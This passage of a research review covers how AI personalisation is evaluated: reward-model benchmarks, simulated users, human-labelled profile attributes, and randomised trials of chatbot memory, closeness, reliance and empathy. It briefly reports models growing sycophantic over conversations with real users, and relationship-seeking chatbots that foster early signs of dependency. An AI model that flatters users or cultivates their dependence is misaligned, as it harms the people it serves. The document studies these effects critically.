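Adding users' raw histories to the prompt made ordinary reward models less accurate, probably because their training had not included such material. When a separate model first turned the history into a list of likely criteria, the reward models regained the lost accuracy and often did slightly better than they had without the history.

A reward model's accuracy on pairs is also a doubtful guide to the quality of the responses it leads to in use. Ma and colleagues used each of six reward models to choose the best of 16 responses and, separately, to train a small language model. A model judge then scored the results against the users' criteria. The rank correlation between these scores and benchmark accuracy was 0.26 for choosing and 0.37 for training. The most accurate reward model came first in both uses, but the least accurate one came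 second. With only six models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. These figures don't support the researchers' claim that their benchmark faithfully predicts performance in use, although two earlier benchmarks had even lower correlations, between 0.03 and 0.14.

### Following preferences through long conversations

A chatbot with memory also has to notice a preference, retain it and apply it much later. *Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a benchmark, RealPref, which has 100 invented users with 13 preferences each. Ten of these appear in the user's conversation history, and the model has to infer the other three from those ten. Each of the ten is expressed in four ways, ranging from an outright statement to reactions that reveal the preference only over several conversations. The researchers padded the histories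 with unrelated chat, up to 247,000 tokens, and then gave the model a request to which one preference was relevant.

Scores depended heavily on the question format. With four options, models had similar scores, far above the 25% expected by chance. When models saw only one option and had to judge whether it was suitable, scores fell much closer to chance. Guo and colleagues suspect that models find the right option by looking for the odd one out. If a user dislikes crowds, the three wrong options might be a festival, a street market and a stadium, so the right one, a quiet lake, would stand out even to a model that had not read the user's history.

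Open-ended questions separated the models better, with GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini well ahead of the rest. Their scores fell as the history grew longer and the preferences became less explicit. Even at a fixed length of 142,000 tokens, scores were lower when more of the unrelated chat came after the preference. A one-sentence reminder to consider the user's past preferences helped the GPT-5 models about as much as more elaborate methods. This suggests they could often find the preference but did not do so without a reminder. At 247,000 tokens, searching the history for relevant passages worked best.

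GPT-4.1 generated the users, their preferences and their conversations to the researchers' design, so the researchers know the right answer and can vary one condition at a time. The weakness is that a model judge rates each open-ended answer partly on awareness of the user's preference. In practice this means whether the answer mentions the preference, which real users may not care about.

### Human judgements of each step

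*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) tested how closely models agree with people at three steps of prompt-based personalisation: extracting attributes of the user from old conversations, selecting the ones that matter for a new request, and writing a response that uses them. The study used WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and grouped the conversations into users by IP address. Three paid annotators, not the users themselves, made the human judgements.

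In the extraction step, Llama 3.3 70B listed attributes such as "user is a Java developer". The annotators checked 1,983 of these, from 47 real users and 30 invented ones taken from other benchmarks. They doubted or rejected an additional 22% of the attributes when the conversations were real. Over half of the doubtful attributes were overgeneralisations, such as concluding from a single translation request that someone is learning French. Another 16% came from treating the content of a task as a fact about the person, as when a fictional cover letter led to the claim that the user had five years of marketing experience. *Who Is Personalization Actually For?*, the Language Interaction Lab's summary of its own study, reports that these faults barely exist in synthetic data, where the traits are clean by design.

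In the selection step, the annotators and five models labeled 3,969 combinations of an attribute and a request. An attribute counted as relevant if it should change the response in any way. Each annotator marked about 20% as relevant, while the models marked 40% to 60%. One small model marked "the user is a creative individual" as relevant to a factual question about musical modes and scales. In ordinary use, the share of relevant attributes is probably below 20%, because the researchers had already dropped combinations of user and request with fewer than two potentially relevant attributes.

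Zhang and colleagues report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two people who each mark 20% of attributes at random agree 68% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8), so the annotators' average kappa of 0.426 corresponds to agreement on about 82% of attributes. The models agreed with each other more closely, with a kappa of 0.597, but the average kappa between a human and a model was only 0.300.

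Selecting too many attributes is enough to explain most of that gap. Suppose a model selects half of all attributes, including every one of the 20% that a person selects. The two agree on 70% of attributes, chance agreement is 50%, and kappa is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. A model that selects half of all attributes therefore could not exceed 0.4, even if it never missed a relevant one. The actual models selected 82% to 98% of the attributes that most annotators considered relevant, but only 27% to 37% of their selections met that standard. The models agree closely with each other partly because they all select too many attributes, so averaging several model judges would not remove the error.

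For the writing step, the researchers supplied only attributes that a majority of annotators had selected. The annotators then compared each personalised response with a generic one on a five-point scale, where 3 means no preference. They rated 54.6% of the personalised responses equal to or worse than the generic ones, but the average rating was 3.18, so personalisation helped very slightly overall. Personalised responses from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored a little above 3, while those from Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 scored below 3.

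The same five models also served as judges, and all of them gave higher average scores than the annotators, ranging from 3.41 to 4.02. One reason is that several open-weight judges favoured responses that explicitly mentioned a user attribute, with phrases such as "Given your interest in machine learning". For the annotators, a mention made a difference of only 0.03 points. GPT-5.4 was close to the annotators in this respect, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked such responses down by 0.39 points, more than the annotators did. Models that mentioned attributes more often in their own responses also tended to score mentions more favourably, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across the five. A developer who uses one model both to write and to grade responses is therefore unlikely to notice that it mentions attributes often.

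The judges' scores correlated with the average human rating at between 0.11 and 0.38, while the annotators' ratings correlated with each other at only 0.33. The best judges therefore ranked responses about as well as another stranger would, although matching an average is somewhat easier than matching one person. Llama 3.3 had the highest correlation but also the most inflated scores, so a judge can apparently rank responses as well as any other judge and still greatly exaggerate how much personalisation improves them.

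Training on the human labels repaired some of these faults:

- **Extraction:** A small classifier detected 93% of the problematic attributes, though about four in ten of its warnings were false alarms. Sending the flagged attributes back for revision raised the share that people accepted from 58% to over 90%, in a test on 250 attributes.
- **Selection:** After training, the share of a small model's selections that matched the annotators' rose from 27% to 61%. It also became more cautious, and found 67% of the relevant attributes instead of 94%.
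- **Judging responses:** Reward models trained on the annotators' ratings reached a correlation of only about 0.3, no better than the strongest untrained judges.

The difference makes sense. Models err in a consistent direction when they extract and select attributes, so a modest number of labels can correct the errors. Whether a personalised response is better is much more a matter of taste, and a personalised system should not aim for the average taste of three strangers. Language Interaction Lab similarly warns that a single human standard would remove the variation that personalisation is supposed to serve.

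For the same reason, the 54.6% does not measure how often users themselves would see no improvement. A user might appreciate a detail that looks pointless to an outsider, or dislike one that looks thoughtful. *UXBench Pro* (2026) found that the apparent value of personalisation depends strongly on whether the evaluator knows the user. It also found that responses based on a profile won 50.2% of comparisons with no earlier dialogue but only 39.6% after four or more turns, presumably because the conversation had revealed what the user wanted. A benchmark of only opening messages will therefore tend to overstate what a profile adds.

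### PRISM-X's simulated participants

*PRISM-X* directly compared real and simulated users by running the whole experiment a second time with GPT-4o playing each participant. GPT-4o received the participant's demographics, instructions for how an AI should behave and description of their own values. In one version, it read the participant's real conversations with the four models and ranked the models. In the other, it held its own conversations with the models before ranking them.

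The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / total pairs

Suppose a participant ranks four models A, B, C, D and the simulator ranks them B, A, D, C. Of the six possible pairs, the rankings order four the same way and two differently (A and B, C and D), so Kendall's τ is (4 − 2) / 6 ≈ 0.33. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and random rankings average 0.

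People are not perfectly consistent either, so the researchers also compared each participant's ranking with the order implied by their own 0–100 ratings. The share of pairs in the same order, shown in the table, was calculated from tau.

| Compared with the participant's ranking | Average tau | Pairs in the same order | Favourite model identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0 | 50% | 25% |
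| Simulator after its own conversations | 0.11 | 56% | 32% |
| Simulator reading the participant's conversations | 0.22 | 61% | 40% |
| Participant's own ratings | 0.57 | 79% | 69% |

The participants gave their ratings and rankings in the same sitting, so 0.57 is a demanding standard. They might have agreed with themselves less if they had repeated the task a month later. Even so, the simulators were much closer to chance than to the participants' own consistency.

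Yet their estimates of the four models' overall strengths correlated at 0.98 and 0.99 with those from the human rankings. This is possible because errors about individuals can cancel out across a population. Suppose 60% of people prefer one model to another. A simulator that picks the first model at random 60% of the time gets the overall result right, but agrees with individual people only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time on average.

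The overall ranking was also fairly easy to get right. Simulated and real participants favoured longer answers equally, and the two fine-tuned models wrote the longest first responses while the prompted model wrote the shortest, so counting characters would have produced most of the ranking. The small difference between the personalised and the pooled model was harder to get right, and the simulator given the real conversations ranked those two in the wrong order.

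The simulators also had a strong position bias. Real participants gave first place to the model in each of the four positions between 23% and 29% of the time. The simulator that held its own conversations favoured the first model in its input 44.9% of the time and the last only 7.2%. For the simulator that read the participants' conversations, the figures were 33.8% and 15.0%. Shuffling the models removes this bias from the overall result, but not from individual rankings.

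Simulated conversations also differed from real ones in other ways. Simulated users preferred standard policy debates, such as universal basic income and remote work, while real people also brought up abortion, immigration and recent news. Real users' messages averaged 7.3 on a ten-point scale for naturalness, while simulated users' messages averaged 2.3. Simulated users often repeated phrases from their profiles, and they resembled each other much more than real people did, especially when discussing emotional wellbeing. This similarity is a particular problem for personalisation research, which depends on differences between people.

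As a result, the models under test gave answers that were 0.9 points more specific and 1.3 points more opinionated, on a ten-point scale, with simulated users than with real ones. Sycophancy also developed differently over a conversation. When a real user became more agreeable, the model tended to become more agreeable in its next message, whereas with a simulated user it tended to become less so. A test with simulated users could therefore miss sycophancy that builds up over a conversation with a real person.

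### A research assistant tested on its users

After their survey, Balepur and colleagues ran an experiment comparing automatic and human evaluation. They built MyScholarQA, a deep research system that searches the scientific literature and writes a long report. It infers a profile from papers that a researcher selects, proposes actions such as adding a section on a particular method, and writes the report following the actions the researcher approves.

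They first tested it on synthetic users made from sets of published papers, with a model judge and 16 metrics. About 97% of the statements in the profiles were consistent with the papers they cited. When given a synthetic user's papers, the judge preferred personalised actions to generic ones more than 90% of the time. But in a preliminary study, five real users had liked the two types about equally.

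In the main study, 21 computer scientists used the system in 90-minute interviews and were satisfied with 73% of its profile statements, actions and results. Their complaints revealed nine common types of error that the automatic metrics had missed. Profiles used technical terms that did not fit the person's field, or presented something true of one paper as true of all their work. Proposed actions were often too narrow, and reports too vague. An outsider would struggle to detect some of the less common problems, such as accurate but unimportant statements about the user.

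The researchers then tried to detect these errors with model judges. For each type of error, they took items that a user had disliked and grouped each with two that the same user had liked, so always guessing "liked" would be right two thirds of the time. Four judges received a definition of the problem and six examples, and none did significantly better than that. The test was deliberately hard, because one of the liked items was always close in style to the disliked one. A judge trained on more data might succeed, but the results show that writing a better list of criteria is not enough.

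The study is stronger as a test of evaluation methods than as evidence for personalisation. The 21 participants did not rate a generic system, so the 73% has no baseline. All five people in the preliminary study preferred their personalised reports to generic ones, but they had chosen the actions themselves, and the reports may have been better because of more detailed instructions rather than the profile.

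### What each method can establish

| Method | Reasonable use | Question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to a user's text | Testing whether a model can imitate someone's writing | Would the person prefer the imitation? |
| Swapped profile, with matched records | Showing that a system uses something specific to one person | Does this make the answer better for them? |
| Accuracy on pairs | Comparing reward models on the same data, against a baseline without user data | Will the more accurate model lead to better responses? |
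| Preferences in long conversations | Finding out when a model forgets or overlooks a preference | Did the user want it applied here? |
| Model judge | Checking definite requirements, such as accurate citations | How much did personalisation help, and whom? |
| Simulated users | Ruling out clearly weaker systems before a human study | Which of two similar systems is better, and for which people? |

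Newer simulators may do better. *PRISM-X* used GPT-4o, which was no longer a leading model when the paper was published, and simply told it to act as each participant. The paper describes its results as showing the limits of this common method, not of simulation in general. It lists several more advanced approaches, including HumanLM, which trains a simulator to match people's real behaviour, and another method that trains simulators to stay in character over many turns. Such training could plausibly reduce the position bias and the unnatural style. Because *PRISM-X* released its human and simulated data together, developers can test a new simulator on the same people and see how close it comes to a tau of 0.57.

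Like a personalised model, a simulator is limited to the information in the profile and the conversation. If neither reveals why someone prefers one answer, even a more capable simulator has to guess. The DeepPersona system generates personas with hundreds of invented attributes, which may make simulated users more varied but provides no new information about any real person.

Evaluation can also become circular when the simulated user and the personalised model receive the same profile. Language Interaction Lab gives the example of a chatbot that recommends a computer-themed holiday to someone who once mentioned being a software developer. A simulated user with "software developer" in its profile might well make the same mistaken inference and approve of the recommendation.

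## Google DeepMind's five-day trial: usefulness, closeness and reliance

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind trial of how closeness and reliance develop. In the trial, 992 people talked with a chatbot about their relationships once a day for five days. The researchers randomly assigned each person a chatbot with no personal data, one with a memory of earlier sessions, or one with a profile from a long survey. They preregistered the trial, recording their main questions and planned analyses in advance.

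### How the researchers made and used the profiles

Everyone completed the survey before joining a group. It took about 26 minutes and covered work, income, health, personality, politics, moral values, hobbies, goals and recent events such as a divorce or the loss of a job. For the survey group, Gemini 3.1 Pro turned the answers into a plain-English description. For example, a score of 4 out of 5 for focus became "often stays on task". The chatbot received the same description every day and kept nothing from earlier conversations.

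For the memory group, a language model summarised each day's conversation in two parts, one listing specific facts about the user and the other giving a neutral account of the discussion. Each new summary incorporated the previous one. The chatbot had no information about its user on the first day, and by the fifth day it had a summary of the previous four conversations.

The survey description was broad, and much of it had little to do with relationships. The memory was narrower, but it came from conversations on closely related subjects. The five topics were the user's idea of a healthy relationship, how they give and receive affection, their boundaries with a particular person, an occasion when someone hurt them, and a difficult conversation they needed to have.

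Both methods are prompt-based personalisation. The personalised chatbots were instructed to use only relevant details and to avoid announcing the information they had, but also to give very few generic responses. The control chatbot received no such instructions, so the groups differed in their instructions as well as their data.

### Separating exposure from personalisation

After each conversation of 15 to 20 minutes, participants rated the chatbot. The researchers analysed these daily ratings with a model of this form:

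rating = baseline + G × group + S × session + X × group × session + personal differences + noise

Here "group" is 1 for a personalised group and 0 for the control group. The analysis estimates G and X separately for memory and survey.

- G is the difference between a personalised group and the control group at the start.
- S is the change per session in the control group.
- X is the extra change per session in the personalised group.

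The personal differences give each participant their own starting level and, where possible, their own trend, so someone who always rates generously does not distort the comparison. If the chatbot's memory gradually brought people closer to it, X would be positive.

Participants rated closeness by picking which of seven pictures best described their relationship with the chatbot. Each picture showed one circle for the participant and one for the chatbot, with the overlap increasing from picture to picture. Closeness rose by 0.15 points per session in the control group, or 0.6 points from the first session to the fifth. The rise per session was 0.03 points larger with memory and 0.02 points smaller with the survey profile, but neither difference was statistically significant. Average closeness across the sessions was 4.16 in the control group, 4.18 with memory and 4.22 with the survey profile.

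Akbulut and colleagues conclude that repeated exposure did more than personalisation to raise ratings of closeness, competence and usefulness. Their evidence on personalisation is stronger than their evidence on exposure, because they randomly assigned the type of chatbot but not the number of sessions. Ratings could also have risen because people got used to the questions or, if everyone discussed the topics in the same order, because later topics were more personal. The trend also covers only the 999 of 1,107 participants who finished, and those who left may have liked the chatbot less. Similar proportions left each group, so the comparison between groups is still fair.

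### Participants noticed the personalisation but felt no closer

At the end of the trial, participants rated how much the chatbot seemed to know them and tailor its answers. On a seven-point scale, the memory group scored 0.80 points higher than the control group (d = 0.67), and the survey group scored 0.94 points higher (d = 0.79). Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by a standard deviation, which measures how much scores vary. With d = 0.67, a random member of the memory group would give a higher score than a random member of the control group about 68% of the time.

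So people noticed the personal data. Most of their other ratings hardly changed.

| Outcome | Memory, d | Survey, d | Type of analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot seemed personalised | 0.67 | 0.79 | Check that the treatment worked |
| Closeness, average over sessions | 0.03 | 0.08 | Preregistered |
| Impossible suggestions accepted | 0.05 | 0.07 | Preregistered |
| Self-reported disclosure over the five days | 0.00 | −0.05 | Preregistered |
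| Regret about sharing information | 0.08 | 0.13 | Preregistered |
| Usefulness, extra change per session | 0.03 | 0.02 | Exploratory |
| Competence, first session | −0.04 | 0.01 | Exploratory |
| Liking for the chatbot | −0.06 | −0.04 | Exploratory |
| Self-efficacy | −0.09 | 0.00 | Exploratory |
| Creepiness | −0.11 | −0.04 | Exploratory |

Only the difference in the first row is statistically significant. Self-efficacy here means people's confidence in their ability to solve problems, which personalisation might weaken if they came to rely on the chatbot. For usefulness, the published figures compare how fast the ratings rose but don't separately estimate the difference in level.

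The researchers corrected the preregistered results for the number of tests, but not the exploratory ones. They made roughly thirty exploratory comparisons with the control group, so one or two would probably look significant by chance. One of the paper's captions also suggests that memory made the chatbot less creepy and that the survey profile may have increased regret, but neither difference was significant.

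*PRISM-X* found that people's sense of personalisation mostly followed how much they liked an answer. In this trial, by contrast, people with a personalised chatbot recognised it as such but liked it no better and did not find it more competent. A likely reason is that users gave the control chatbot most of the relevant information during the conversation, for example by spending 15 minutes describing a conflict with a sister, and any chatbot can use such information. *UXBench Pro* similarly found that a profile helped less once a conversation was under way. Personal data might matter more for short requests that leave out the background.

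### A test of reliance with paperclips

To measure over-reliance, the researchers asked participants to list up to 20 uses for a paperclip. An optional panel showed 20 suggestions from an AI assistant. Ten were plausible, such as resetting a router, and ten were supposedly impossible, such as slicing loaves of bread. Participants believed they would earn $0.10 for each valid use and another $2 if every use was valid, so copying an impossible one appeared to cost them money. The researchers counted how many impossible suggestions each person copied.

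On average, people in the memory group accepted 0.12 more impossible suggestions than those in the control group, and people in the survey group accepted 0.17 more, each with a standard error of 0.20. The 95% confidence intervals are about −0.3 to 0.5 and −0.2 to 0.6, so personalisation probably raised the average by less than one suggestion, if at all.

In an exploratory analysis, the memory group accepted on average 0.48 more of the plausible suggestions (p = 0.027, d = 0.17). Memory may have made people somewhat more willing to use the assistant's help without making them less critical of it. The difference could also be one of the chance results expected from so many tests.

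The task is a weak measure of over-reliance. Several of the "impossible" uses are possible. A magnetised paperclip can serve as a compass needle, and one laid across a battery's terminals can start a fire. The suggestions were also the same for everyone and unrelated to the user's life. Someone who rejects a silly use for a paperclip might still follow poor advice about leaving a partner, especially from a chatbot that seems to understand the relationship.

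### What people disclosed

Participants in all groups rated their conversations as more intimate over time, by about 0.11 points per session on a seven-point scale. Personalisation made no difference to these ratings, or to participants' answers to a final questionnaire about how much they had disclosed. Both results come from preregistered analyses.

Participants may have revealed slightly more about themselves when the model had memory. In an exploratory analysis, Gemini 3.1 Pro split their messages into single statements and counted those that revealed a feeling, an opinion, a personal experience or a fact about the speaker. The count rose by 0.156 per session in the control group, and by 0.096 more per session with memory (p = 0.011). The average count was about 10% higher with memory than without personal data (3.34 versus 3.04), but this difference was not quite significant after correction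 (p = 0.052, d = 0.25). Opinions and personal experiences accounted for most of the increase.

A higher count does not necessarily mean that people revealed more sensitive information, because "I prefer red wine over white" and an admission of an affair each count as one disclosure. A chatbot that remembers yesterday's conversation also gives people a reason to report what has happened since. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may have shared more without noticing, but say that confirming this would require analysing what they shared. If the effect is real, it would reinforce itself, because each disclosure can enter the next day's summary.

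### The first-session drop in advice uptake

Each day, participants rated how much they agreed that they would act on the chatbot's advice. After the first session, agreement was 0.34 points lower in the memory group than in the control group (p = 0.003, d = −0.35) and 0.39 points lower in the survey group (p < 0.001, d = −0.41). These results are exploratory, but they are among the strongest differences in the trial, and they are contrary to the usual worry that personalisation makes advice harder to resist.

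One explanation Akbulut and colleagues discuss is reactance, the tendency to push back against unwelcome influence. A chatbot that appears to know someone before building rapport may seem presumptuous. This could fit the survey group, but the memory group's chatbot had no memories on the first day, so it could not have put anyone off by knowing too much about them.

The two groups did share the same instructions for personalising, and the researchers acknowledge in a footnote that this may explain the drop. A chatbot told that it has the user's personal context, and that few of its answers should be generic, may behave oddly when the context is empty, perhaps by guessing. The published instructions for the personalised chatbots also contain guidance on matching the user's tone and not escalating emotions. The published control instructions lack this guidance, although the paper describes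 it as applying to all groups. The drop was almost as large without any data as with a full profile, so the instructions are a more likely cause than the data.

Every comparison with the control group has the same problem, including those on later days, because user data and personalising instructions always came together. A fourth group with the instructions and a permanently empty profile would have separated their effects. The comparison between memory and survey is less affected by this problem, since those two chatbots had nearly the same instructions.

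The gap narrowed over the week. Uptake rose by 0.08 points per session in the control group and by about 0.05 points more per session in the survey group (p = 0.046). The memory group's extra rise of 0.02 points was not significant. Based on the fitted trends, the survey group was still between 0.1 and 0.2 points behind the control group by the fifth session, and the memory group was about a quarter of a point behind.

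A larger trial from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, found the opposite effect on what people later reported doing. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 people in the UK talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and a control group discussed hobbies. For half of those seeking advice, the model received their demographics, questionnaire answers and answers to questions about their chosen area. Two to three weeks later, 77.7% of this half said they had followed the advice, compared with 73.6% of the other half. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.2 to 8 percentage points, so the effect may be very small.

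The two trials differed in their measures and data, which makes their results easier to reconcile. One measured intentions on the same day, and the other measured reported behaviour weeks later. Luettgau and colleagues asked about the area in which the person wanted advice, and they suggest that this helped the model give more feasible suggestions. The DeepMind profile would often have been irrelevant. This agrees with the earlier finding that a system gains more from selecting relevant data than from having a lot of it.

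People can follow advice without benefiting from it, and the DeepMind trial did not measure well-being, so it cannot show whether the advice helped anyone. In the UK trial, people whose model had their personal data reported slightly higher well-being at follow-up than other advice-seekers (0.05 on the study's combined scale, interval 0.01 to 0.08), but they did no better than people who had chatted about hobbies. Talking about a problem had lowered well-being immediately afterwards, and personal data may only have helped people recover from that drop.

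### Comfort with human advisers

Before and after the five days, participants rated on a seven-point scale how comfortable they would feel asking for personal advice from a chatbot, an acquaintance, a friend and an expert such as a therapist. Personalisation did not change their comfort with chatbots. However, the survey group's comfort with experts relative to chatbots ended up 0.30 points higher than the control group's (d = 0.29). The difference for friends relative to chatbots was 0.25 points, which was not quite significant after correction.

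The result for experts is the only preregistered difference between a personalised group and the control group that remained significant. However, the researchers disclose that they replaced the planned separate analyses for each type of adviser with a single combined one. The 0.30 figure is also a change in the gap between comfort with experts and comfort with chatbots. Because the survey group was 0.07 points less comfortable with chatbots than the control group, its direct advantage in comfort with experts was about 0.23 points.

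Akbulut and colleagues think that five days of AI advice made the control and memory groups less comfortable about asking people, and that the questionnaire protected the survey group from this effect. They suggest that a chatbot working from a questionnaire seems mechanical, whereas one that recalls yesterday's conversation seems more like a person and so replaces people more easily. However, the memory group did not feel closer to its chatbot than the survey group did, as it probably would have if this explanation were right.

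It is also uncertain whether AI conversations caused any loss. Every participant talked to a chatbot, so the trial cannot show how comfort would have changed without one. The published coefficients compare final comfort with people to final comfort with chatbots, adjusted for the earlier ratings. They do not show how much each changed over the trial. The question about chatbots also changed, from one that gave ChatGPT and Gemini as examples to one about the chatbot the participant had just used all week.

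After the study, participants in every group found it more acceptable for people to seek advice, care and friendship from AI and to share intimate information with it. In exploratory analyses, the shift for advice was smaller in the personalised groups (d = −0.23 for memory and −0.16 for survey), and the shift for care was smaller in the memory group (d = −0.16). As with advice uptake, personalisation seems to have left people slightly more reserved, though the different instructions could again be responsible.

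### What a trial of this size can exclude

The researchers designed the trial to detect effects of d = 0.30 or more. They aimed for 380 people per group, which would give at least a 90% chance of detecting such an effect after correction for multiple tests, and ended up with about 330. For a simple comparison of two groups of n people, the standard error of d is roughly

√(2/n) = √(2/330) ≈ 0.078

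Without correction, the trial would detect a true effect of 0.30 about 97% of the time, one of 0.20 about 73% of the time, and one of 0.10 only about 25% of the time. Correction lowers all three figures. A non-significant difference is therefore good evidence against a moderate effect but weak evidence against a small one.

Confidence intervals are more informative than significance tests here. The survey group's average closeness was 0.06 points above the control group's, with a 95% interval of about −0.20 to 0.32. An effect of half a point on the seven-point scale is therefore very unlikely, but an effect of a fifth of a point is quite possible. For comparison, closeness in the control group rose by 0.6 points over the week.

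The effect sizes also have different meanings for different outcomes. For daily ratings, the researchers divided the effect by the variation in people's ratings around their own trends. This is smaller than the variation between people, so the values of d are larger than the usual calculation would give. The published standard errors imply that participants' average closeness ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.7 points. With the usual calculation, the survey group's d for closeness would fall from 0.08 to about 0.04, and the first-session drops in advice uptake would shrink from 0.35 and 0.41 to roughly 0.25.

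Small effects can still matter for a product with hundreds of millions of users, particularly if they accumulate. Five days may be too short for effects to build up, and average results are weak evidence about people who are lonely or in crisis. The trial also tested only the use of information that users had stated. The chatbot was not instructed to infer further traits, although a commercial system might do so.

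### Four weeks with a chatbot that remembers

A longer trial with more people can detect smaller effects. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports one run at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. In it, 2,028 UK adults signed up to talk with a version of Llama 3.1 70B for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly varied whether the model remembered earlier conversations, whether people discussed personal matters or British politics, and how strongly the model acted like a friend.

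The last of these was the study's main subject. The researchers trained a steering vector, a list of numbers that can be added to or subtracted from the model's internal activity as it writes. Adding it made the model warmer and more likely to show emotion or claim experiences of its own, while subtracting it made the model colder and more formal. They called these directions relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding, and tested each at two strengths, along with the unsteered model.

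Memory worked much as it did in the DeepMind trial. GPT-4o summarised each conversation, including facts about the user, their feelings, the advice they had received and anything the model had said about itself. From the second day, the model's prompt included these summaries and an instruction to use them. Participants noticed the difference, rating the model's memory at 83.6 out of 100 with the summaries and 33.0 without them.

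Despite this, memory had no significant effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful people found the model, or on their emotional health (depression, anxiety and general well-being) or social health (loneliness and social connection). It did change how people thought about AI. On a 100-point scale from "tool" to "friend", people who used the model with memory placed it 2.98 points closer to "friend" (95% interval 0.47 to 5.50). They also rated AI systems as seeming 4.53 points more conscious.

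The friend effect is only about a tenth of a standard deviation, judging by the width of its interval. The DeepMind trial had about a one-in-four chance of detecting an effect of that size, so its null result for closeness does not contradict this finding. The two trials also measured different things, since someone can see a chatbot as slightly more like a friend without feeling closer to it. Here too, the instruction to use the memory may have contributed to the effect along with the memory itself.

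The model's manner mattered much more than its memory. The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the relationship-avoiding ones, in points out of 100.

| Outcome | Effect of a relationship-seeking manner |
|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |
| More like a friend than a tool | +14.5 |
| AI seems conscious | +11.0 |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 |
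| Reliance on the model between sessions | +2.7 |
| Comfort with disclosing personal matters | +2.5 |

The friendlier model's advantage in engagement shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth. Sadness at the end of the week's conversations grew over the month, while the feeling of being understood declined. After four weeks, the relationship-seeking versions had not measurably improved emotional or social health. Kirk and colleagues conclude that ratings from a single conversation overestimate how much people will like such a model in the long run, which is a reason for caution about short-term preferences like those in *PRISM-X*.

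The researchers also classified 23% of participants as wanting the model more while liking it less, which they regard as an early sign of dependency. They estimate that for every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more would show this pattern. They measured wanting with a weekly question about sadness, which is far from a clinical diagnosis.

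The decline in feeling understood contrasts with the steady rise in closeness over DeepMind's five days. The measures, models and topics all differed, but part of the rise may have been due to novelty. Kirk and colleagues could study exposure better because they also ran a parallel trial in which 1,506 people had only one session. People in the four-week trial had twice the odds of the single-session group of choosing to say goodbye to the model at the end, which took up their own time. The researchers did not randomly assign people to one trial or the other, so this comparison is also only suggestive.

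People can also mistake a friendly manner for personal knowledge. Among people whose model had no memory, those with a relationship-seeking version rated it 13.2 points more personalised. Kirk and colleagues suggest that this illusion may explain why real memory added so little.

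## Empathy and agreement: how models respond when they know the user

The four-week trial showed that a friendly manner alone can make people feel more understood. Separating empathic wording, perceived empathy and benefit helps to show what personal data adds. Anyone who reads the transcript can see empathic wording, such as "that must have been hard". Perceived empathy is the user's judgement that the model understood them. Benefit means that the user is better off afterwards, which neither empathic wording nor perceived empathy guarantees.

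Personal data could change both how a model phrases things and what it claims. A model might correct a user's mistakes gently, or it might stop correcting them.

### Measuring empathy as users perceive it

Most tests of empathy in chatbots ask outsiders to label transcripts. Suh, Le and colleagues (2025), in *SENSE-7*, asked the users themselves. Over about four weeks, 109 employees of a large technology company brought a chatbot their own tasks and problems, from drafting emails to a conflict with a friend. After each conversation they went back and rated every response from 1 to 5 for overall empathy and on seven dimensions, or marked it as one where empathy was not relevant. The dimensions describe behaviour that a user can observe, so nobody has to decide whether a machine feels anything:

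- **Affective understanding:** recognising the user's feelings.
- **Cognitive understanding:** grasping the user's point of view and goals.
- **Response appropriateness:** adapting to the user, including when to give advice.
- **Prosocial expression:** showing concern and a wish to help.
- **Interest:** showing curiosity and attention.
- **Contextual understanding:** taking the user's circumstances into account.
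- **Relational continuity:** recalling earlier details and using them.

The last two depend most directly on data about the user.

Participants considered empathy relevant to 45.9% of the responses. At the end of each conversation, they also gave the chatbot seven overall ratings, which were correlated almost as strongly as if they measured one thing. Participants most often chose cognitive understanding as the most important dimension. One explained that an agent has to understand what the user wants before it can help with any problem.

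Participants did not always perceive empathic wording as empathy. One participant, worried about several projects at once, received seven suggestions and replied that they were overwhelming. The chatbot apologised and offered three more. The participant rated that reply "poor" and called its empathy superficial. Another participant felt heard when the chatbot referred to something they had mentioned earlier in the conversation, cutting a dog's walks short.

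After adjustment for other factors, conversations with at least one poorly rated response received overall empathy ratings 0.66 points lower on the five-point scale than those with none. This is a large difference, but the same person gave both ratings, so general disappointment with the conversation could have lowered both.

It is hard for an outsider to tell how empathetic a user found a conversation. GPT-4o was given 672 of the conversations and asked to predict the users' average ratings on a five-level scale. It was right 48.7% of the time, while always guessing "very good" would have been right 46.7% of the time. Its predictions ranked conversations somewhat better than chance, with a correlation of 0.37. Participants sometimes marked a response down for lacking something they had never asked for, such as videos, which no one could have known from the transcript.

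Standard profile data would not have helped much either. Participants' gender, age, and questionnaire scores for empathy and emotional regulation did not significantly predict how empathic they found the chatbot. Other stable differences between participants accounted for about a fifth of the variation in ratings. Some of that variation may arise because some people give higher scores in general. The rest would be individual taste, which a system would have to learn from each person's reactions.

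### Whether personal data raises perceived empathy

Suh and colleagues randomly assigned participants to one of four chatbots. Participants gave the highest ratings to GPT-4 with an instruction to be empathic along the seven dimensions, which scored 0.35 points above ordinary GPT-4 even though the instruction contained no data about the individual. A third chatbot noted the user's intentions and important details during each conversation and added them to its input. It did no better than ordinary GPT-4, but it ran on the weaker GPT-3.5, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the notes.

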